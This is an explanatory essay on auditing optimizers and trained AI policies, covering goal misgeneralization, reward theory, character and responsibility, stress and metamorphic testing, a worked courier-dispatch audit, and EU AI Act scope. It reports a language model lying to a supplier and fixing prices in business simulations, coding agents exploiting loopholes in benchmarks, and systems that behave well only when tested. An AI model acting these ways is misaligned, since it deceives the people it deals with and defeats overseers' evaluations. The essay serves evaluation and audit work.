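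Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on the observer, but this undermines an audit less than they suggest. Orseau and colleagues already call their definition relative. Two auditors who consider the same goals and use the same data will get the same score. If two goals predict the same behaviour, the auditors need a situation where the predictions differ.

### The agent that ran past the coin

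In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles skilfully.

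The agent showed goal misgeneralization: it kept its skills in new conditions but no longer used them to get what the reward was for. Unlike reward hacking, this behaviour scores badly on the reward, which was correct all along. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not determine which of the two the agent would learn to do.

A careful engineer could have noticed that the coin never moved during training, but would have learned from this only that the agent might have learned something other than what was intended. Someone had to move the coin to find out what the agent had learned. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

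In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful the agent collected more than it could use. Arghal and colleagues found a similar attraction to keys in their language model, although their task did not reward collecting them. In a maze with no locked door, the model still picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the exit and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It may have learned from written descriptions of games that keys are worth having, but the experiment did not test this.

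Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, drew a general lesson about training in an essay called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In a common form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the numbers in the policy's network by

α × G × ∇ ln π(action | state),

where ∇ ln π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, G is the return that followed, and α sets the size of the step. A high return makes the action more likely in similar situations. Nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent the reward or try to obtain it. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without being what the statue depicts. The claim that a policy wants reward therefore needs evidence of its own.

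Turner's argument applies to policies that people train with a reward and then run without it, but not to a solver or the cooling controller, which score their options on the objective while they run. Even for trained policies, the reward is often a good guide to what they do. The traffic controllers that blocked the ramp, for example, did what the speed reward favoured. An auditor can start by predicting that a policy will do what its reward favours, then look for situations where it doesn't.

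### Honest children and hurried students

Character requires dispositions that fit together and hold across different kinds of situation, and there is little evidence that optimizers' dispositions do either. The heating controller in Darmstadt behaved the same way when it moved from a simulator to a real factory, but its task was the same in both. The pricing algorithms mostly stopped setting high prices when they faced new competitors. The tax planner's preferences reversed when different workers had access to wood. Most optimizers face only one kind of situation, so they cannot show consistency across several. A route planner, for example, never faces a choice that calls for courage or honesty.

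People may not meet this standard either. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. Children's results on different tests correlated at only about 0.23 on average, so a child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those in a great hurry.

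The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris took a more moderate position in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepts that people have stable traits, but argues that most are "local", such as being honest about exam answers, and tell us little about how someone will behave in other situations. Both positions are known as situationism.

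One reply is that a single test is a poor measure of anyone. If tests correlate at r on average, the expected correlation between the totals of two sets of n tests is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If single tests correlate at 0.23, the averages of two sets of nine tests should correlate at 0.73. Honesty in general may therefore be fairly stable, even though the result of one test is a poor predictor of the result of another. Other philosophers reply that character lies in a person's reasons. A student who hurried past the man may have felt obliged to the people who were waiting. That reply is hard to apply to an optimizer, which may have no reasons beyond its score.

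Doris's local traits describe well what auditors have found in optimizers. A solver that minimises buses uses up spare minutes wherever that saves a bus, and it may do so more reliably than any person follows a habit. Knowing this is enough to predict next year's timetable. Calling the solver reckless would suggest that it is also careless with other things, which nobody has shown.

Language models that run businesses are better candidates for having character because they face more varied situations. Claude Fable 5's lie to its supplier and its price-fixing are limited evidence of a general ruthlessness, because both come from business simulations in which the model's job was to make money. Its behavior in an unrelated task would be better evidence, such as whether it admits its own mistakes when reporting to the owner.

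### Does the vocabulary add anything?

An engineer might object that beliefs, goals and traits add nothing to the specification, because anyone can find out what a program does by running it. McCarthy considered this objection for a program whose complete text is available, and gave six reasons to ascribe beliefs and goals anyway:

1. The program's state at a given moment is often impossible to observe directly, and the facts that people do have may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
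2. A full simulation may be far too slow, or require facts about the surroundings that nobody has.
3. Beliefs and goals can support general conclusions that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. They may be easier to understand than the code.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults.
6. They may be the best way to express how two programs differ.

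The second and third reasons are the most relevant to trained policies. The description "it runs to the end of the level" applies even to levels that nobody has simulated, and no one could work it out from the network's numbers. The engineer is right about simple systems like the courier firm's, whose scoring rule is easier to understand than any account of its goals.

McCarthy's reasons support plain descriptions of behaviour as much as mental ones. "It runs to the end of the level" and "it wants to reach the end" lead to the same predictions until someone blocks the usual path. If the agent then finds another way round, the second description is justified.

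### Who answers for the tendency

One objection is that attributing values or character to software shifts blame to it from people. A manager who says that the system "prefers" cheap routes makes it sound as if nobody chose them. Laufer and colleagues argue that optimization always involves choices about values, because people decide what to maximise, which options to consider, what to measure and what to leave out. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, likewise trace the harms of optimization to people's ignorance, errors or focus on short-term goals. In one of their examples, a company gives its employees time slots at the water cooler, which shortens the queue but ends the conversations that helped them work together.

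Saying that an optimizer has preferences can hide the human decisions behind its output, but so can the ordinary language of optimization. Laufer and colleagues warn that people treat "optimal" as if it meant justified, although one can make almost any decision optimal by choosing the right objective and excluding enough alternatives. For example, a manager who has already decided to close a depot can build a model in which closing it is the best plan. Reporting that "the optimal plan closes the depot" then hides the manager's decision at least as well as reporting that "the system prefers to close it".

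Describing a system's tendencies can even make responsibility clearer. Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. If a company minimises the cost of its textiles and ends up with a supplier whose factory is dangerous, the omission was careless if nobody knew about the conditions and deliberate if somebody did. The model looks the same in both cases, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as emails, minutes or an audit report. Once the courier firm has read in an audit report that its solver accepts more late deliveries in one district, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

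Goal misgeneralization is a harder case, because nobody chose to have the agent ignore the coin. But people chose the training levels and the tests, and people would decide whether to deploy such a system. Deciding how much testing is enough is also a value judgment, because it weighs the time and money spent on protecting other people against the risk they bear.

An audit finding can describe a solver's tendency and identify who can change it, as in "Under the 40-minute limit that the district approved, the solver schedules many buses to arrive more than 20 minutes early." If the finding instead says "The solver is indifferent to children who wait in the cold," readers may argue about whether software can be indifferent.

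## How behavioural evaluation differs from that of chatbots

Evaluators can interview a chatbot and read its reasoning, but they can't do either with a route planner. A route planner is in some ways easier to test, though, because it usually has a written objective and its owner can run it on the same morning's parcels a thousand times.

### Testing without questions

Self-report is weak evidence even about chatbots, so its absence in planning and optimization systems matters less than one might expect. Chatbots' actions can also mislead evaluators. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warned in late 2025 that language models exploit loopholes in the tests they take. For example, coding agents on a bug-fixing benchmark searched the project's version history and found information about later versions of the code. NIST counts such cases as cheating because the result no longer measures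 what the evaluator intended. The model need not have understood that it was doing anything wrong, so the definition also applies to systems that have no understanding.

A written objective helps an auditor find the cause of a fault. Suppose the courier firm's dispatching software leaves a parcel in the van overnight. The auditor can write out a plan that delivers the parcel and calculate its score. If this plan scores lower than the software's plan, the objective favours leaving the parcel behind. If it scores higher, the software failed to find a better plan because of its search or its training. Evaluators can rarely do this with a chatbot because nobody has written down a formula for a good answer.

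Most optimizers can also repeat a run exactly if the auditor fixes the software version, the data and the seed (the number a program uses to generate its random choices). If the auditor then changes one input, any difference in the result is due to that change. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so evaluators have to repeat each test. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, ran their language model ten times on every maze. Some optimizers' runs are also hard to repeat. A solver that stops after 60 seconds may find a better plan on a faster computer, and an optimizer that learns while in use may behave differently later.

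A chatbot's user sees the answer and can complain about it, but most of the people an optimizer affects never see the plan it produces. A customer whose parcel comes late doesn't know that the route planner gave another street priority. An auditor therefore can't rely on complaints and has to decide in advance whose outcomes to record. Some of these people may not appear in the firm's data at all, such as the residents of a street that the planner uses as a shortcut.

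A chatbot's behaviour varies with the wording of a question, while an optimizer's varies with its settings, its data and the other systems around it. For example, pricing algorithms that had learned to keep prices high mostly stopped doing so when researchers gave them new rivals. An audit result therefore applies to the combination of settings, data and surrounding systems that the auditor tested, and the firm may need a new test after changing any of them.

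### Auditing the whole pipeline

A dispatching program's plan depends on travel times that another program estimates. A human may then change the plan, and drivers may not follow it. Each part can pass its own tests while the whole system makes deliveries late.

Suppose a van has 14 stops, with two possible roads to each. Every road takes 30 minutes, but the map software estimates 27 minutes half the time and 33 the other half, so its estimates are right on average. The solver correctly picks the road with the lower estimate. At least one of the two estimates is 27 in three cases out of four, so the average estimate for the chosen road is 28.5 minutes. Over 14 stops, the plan is on average 21 minutes too short, although testing the map software and the solver separately would reveal no fault in either. An auditor would find the problem by comparing planned tour times with actual ones.

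*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty on ships, where the engines, navigation and steering may come from different suppliers. It uses co-simulation, in which each part runs as a separate program and a coordinating program passes outputs between them at set times, so the suppliers don't have to reveal their code. A courier firm could connect its map software, its dispatcher and a model of its drivers in the same way.

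The auditor should run such a simulation with human corrections, to see what customers experience now, and without them, to see what would happen if the experienced dispatcher went on holiday.

### Searching for likely failures

Random test days may not contain the events that would make a plan fail. Adaptive stress testing searches for these events by training an adversary, a second program that chooses disturbances such as traffic jams. The adversary earns a reward for causing a failure, and the reward is smaller if the disturbances are unlikely. Suppose a van driver runs out of working hours after 20 minutes of delay. A single 20-minute breakdown happens on one day in 1,000. Two separate 10-minute delays, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, happen together on one day in 100. A well-trained adversary would find the two smaller delays, which the firm has more reason to prepare for.

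Sitorus and colleagues used this method to test a collision-avoidance system on a simulated ship. The adversary steered two other ships, each of which could change course up to five times. It could observe only part of the simulation, so the researchers gave it a memory of earlier observations. After training on 100 traffic situations, it caused a collision in 68 of them. The memory made little difference on average. Across five training runs, the adversary caused collisions in 66.8 percent of situations, compared with 65.2 percent for a similar adversary without memory. Each run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

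A real ship would not collide in two-thirds of its encounters, because other captains do not try to hit it. The adversary's reward discouraged abrupt turns but encouraged steering towards a collision, so some collisions may have been unavoidable however well the tested ship steered. To count a collision as a fault in the collision-avoidance system, an auditor would need to show that another manoeuvre could have prevented it.

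### Separating faults from impossible tasks

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that checks whether a failure is the policy's fault. It generates 10,000 varied tasks and gives each to both the policy under test and an independent planner. If the planner succeeds and the policy fails, the policy is at fault. If the planner can't find a solution either, AIProbe classes the task as impossible. Similarly, a late parcel should count against a dispatcher only if another plan would have delivered it on time.

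In simulated aircraft collision avoidance, AIProbe found about 54 distinct failures. Two fuzzers, which are programs that repeatedly alter inputs to find some that cause failures, found 9 and 17. The fuzzers ran for 12 hours and tried many more situations than AIProbe, but they often found the same failures again.

In a game where a player has to cross a grid without touching lava, one fuzzer found about 214,000 distinct failures, compared with AIProbe's 6,800. But every failure AIProbe found was an impossible task, such as one where lava cut off the goal, so none came from an avoidable mistake by the player. Many of the fuzzer's failures were probably impossible tasks too, so its larger total is weak evidence about the quality of the policy.

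AIProbe also detected faults that the researchers had introduced deliberately. In one test, three simulated players had to reach different landmarks without colliding. The original policy failed about 98 of 9,939 possible tasks. A policy whose training reward had no penalty for collisions failed about 3,370.

A search for faults wastes effort if it finds the same one thousands of times. Zhou and colleagues searched for weaknesses in evolved scheduling code with a tool that recorded how often each part of the program ran, then used those counts to look for inputs that made the program behave differently. A policy stored in a neural network has no such readable parts, so an auditor would have to compare its actions or the situations it reaches.

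### Changing the input in a known way

The best plan for a day with forty parcels may be unknown, so an auditor can't just mark the software's plan right or wrong. The auditor can instead run a metamorphic test, which changes the input in a way that should have a known effect. Doubling every distance should double the length of the shortest tour. Adding a van cannot make the best plan worse, because the van can stay in the depot. Luo and colleagues' sensitivity tests of the cooling networks used the same idea.

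Arghal and colleagues rotated, mirrored and transposed 300 mazes, and swapped the start with the exit. These changes kept the difficulty the same, and none had a statistically significant effect on how well the language model navigated the mazes. The test could have shown, for example, that the model did worse when the exit was on the left. Adding a useless key should not have mattered either, but it drew the model off course, so a model that passes one metamorphic test may still fail another.

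Even a simple scheduling rule can fail such a test. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ronald Graham studied a rule that gives each free worker the first job on a list that is ready to start. Suppose a warehouse's list has nine jobs, which take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours, in that order. Job 9 can't start until job 1 is finished, and jobs 5 to 8 can't start until job 4 is finished.

Three workers finish everything in 12 hours. With four workers, job 4 starts immediately and finishes after two hours. The workers then take jobs 5 to 8, which come before job 9 on the list, so job 9, which takes nine hours, starts at hour 6 instead of hour 3, and the work takes 15 hours. The rule fits in one sentence, but few people who read it would expect an extra worker to delay the warehouse by three hours. An auditor could discover the delay by adding a worker, without knowing the best schedule.

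### What a proof can cover

Testing covers the inputs someone chose, whereas formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in a stated range. Sitorus and colleagues write that verification becomes impractical for large systems, while testing copes with them but can miss failures.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied verification to 45 neural networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. With two cases per unit, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the researchers wrote a program, Reluplex, that could rule out large groups of combinations at once. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when a fast aircraft is approaching from straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. They also found an input that violated another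 property.

Such a proof applies only to the stated property and range, and someone has to think of the property first. It also covers only the advice at one moment, whereas a collision can result from a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. A courier firm could prove that its solver never plans a tour longer than eight hours, but a driver could still work longer if the estimated travel times were wrong.

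### Passing the test and failing on the road

Some systems behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do. The software detected a laboratory emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and journey length, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by fitting cars with portable equipment to measure emissions during ordinary driving.

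Such behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. The biologist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. To prevent mutations that made them copy themselves faster, he had his system measure each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stopped copying themselves there, but copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

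Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of the main environment. Organisms then evolved that used their faster methods at random, only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He eventually solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the main environment. The organisms had no language and no idea that anyone was testing them. Ofria had simply been deleting those that copied quickly in the test.

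An auditor of a courier firm can make tests hard to recognise by replaying real mornings, giving the dispatcher exactly the same numbers it received then. This is harder to arrange for a chatbot because an invented conversation may look artificial. However, the simulator has to supply everything that follows the dispatcher's first new decision, and its simulation may differ from the real town, so the auditor should compare the results with live deliveries. If the firm uses audit scores to choose between versions of the dispatcher, it may select one that does well only in the audit, so it should keep some tests out of that choice.

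### An audit of a delivery dispatcher

Suppose the courier firm replaces its solver with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy earns points for parcels delivered on time and loses points for kilometres driven. An auditor has the policy, its simulator and two years of delivery records.

The auditor reads the reward, talks to drivers and customer service staff, and lists three suspected tendencies. Before running anything, the auditor also decides what will count as evidence of each:

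| Suspected tendency | What changes within a pair | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Some drivers get better routes because of who they are | The driver's ID number | Any change in the route |
| Late parcels stay in the van | At 13:00, a parcel is an hour late or has five hours left | The parcel is still in the van that night |
| Tours have too little slack | The vans leave on time or late | A driver runs out of hours with parcels on board |

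The auditor fixes the seed and confirms that several days give the same plans when run twice.

For the first test, the auditor picks 400 days at random from the records and changes only a driver's ID number. None of the routes change. If changing the ID altered the route on a share p of days, the chance of seeing no change in 400 independent pairs would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.75 percent, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.75 percent, or about two days in a working year of 300. With n pairs and no differences, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 100 pairs would have given a limit of 3 percent. The result applies to days like those in the records and is weak evidence about kinds of day they don't include, such as the first heavy snowfall.

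The second test also uses 400 pairs:

| What happened to the parcel | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Left in the van only when it was late | 86 |
| Left in the van only when it still had time | 2 |
| Left in the van in both cases | 6 |
| Delivered in both cases | 306 |

The policy left the parcel behind in 92 of 400 cases (23 percent) when it was late and in 8 of 400 (2 percent) when it still had time. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points. A careful reader of the reward could have suspected this tendency, but could not have known how often it would occur.

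The simulator doesn't include the employee who phones drivers each evening about undelivered parcels. Records suggest she gets four out of five delivered, which would reduce the rate for late parcels from 23 to about 5 percent. The auditor reports both figures because the firm might otherwise decide it no longer needs her.

For the third test, the auditor replays 200 days with different delays at the start. To see what slack would achieve, the auditor also runs the policy with a working day that appears ten minutes shorter than it really is. The table shows how often at least one driver runs out of hours with parcels on board:

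| Morning delay | Share of mornings | Current plans | With ten minutes of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 15% | 29% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 88% | 48% |

Weighting each result by how often such mornings occur gives a failure rate of about 16 percent for the current plans and 4 percent with the slack. In a year of 300 working days, that is about 48 bad days compared with 12. If the slack adds 2 percent to the distance driven, the managers can weigh the extra fuel against 36 fewer bad days.

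The auditor recommends the slack and a penalty for every parcel still in a van at night. After the firm retrains the policy with the new reward, the auditor repeats all three tests on different days. This includes the ID-number test, because retraining could create a tendency the old policy did not have.

### When an audit isn't worth its cost

An audit is worth paying for if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose it costs $15,000 and has a one in ten chance of revealing a fault that does $50,000 of harm a year. The expected benefit is $5,000 a year, so the audit pays for itself only if the software will stay in use for more than three years. A firm that leaves harm to customers and drivers out of this calculation will audit too little.

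The firm's old scoring rule was simple enough that it could check it without an audit like this. Simple monitoring can also replace part of an audit. For example, counting the parcels left in the vans every night would reveal missed deliveries, but only after they had happened. Measuring a tendency precisely also has little point if no result would lead anyone to change the software.

The methods that need the most computing time make sense when failures are rare and serious. Five days of computing is justified to find a likely collision between ships, but not to find a slightly longer delivery route.

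### Which optimizers the EU regulates

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. An optimizer falls under the Act only if it counts as AI. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include reinforcement learning and "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. But they exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly), and some systems that use machine learning to speed up established optimization methods.

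The courier firm's trained policy would therefore count as AI, and its scoring rule probably would not. A solver is a less clear case, because it searches for solutions but may use classical heuristics to do so. The guidelines are not binding, and they advise against applying the definition mechanically. They also allow for implicit objectives, which people can deduce from a system's behaviour, so a system without a written objective can still fall under the Act.

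High-risk uses include those listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which reproduces part of the Act. Examples of how the list applies to employment appear in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance. Together they give the following picture:

| System, if it counts as AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and refused shifts | Yes |
| Ride-hailing software that sets drivers' pay by ratings and speed | Yes |
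| Software that dispatches ambulances | Yes |
| Software that assigns children to schools | Yes |
| Optional tips to couriers about busy areas | No |
| Parcel tracking that alerts staff to a wrong route | No |
| School bus routing, stock buying or shop pricing | Not on the list |

Employment software is on the list of high-risk uses if it allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A dispatch system would probably be high-risk if it gave fewer parcels to drivers with a record of slow deliveries, but probably not if it considered only distance and load, even if slow unloaders ended up with less work. Deliveroo's ranking was a high-risk use, but it might not count as AI if it was only a fixed formula. The Platform Work Directive covers such formulas.

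Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of heating or electricity are also on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains in its preamble that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely to optimize performance does not have one. A traffic controller sold only to raise average speed would therefore have no safety function, even if it tended to leave cars standing on a ramp. Since the classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, an audit may be needed to find out how the system behaves.

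The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

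Companies that follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.
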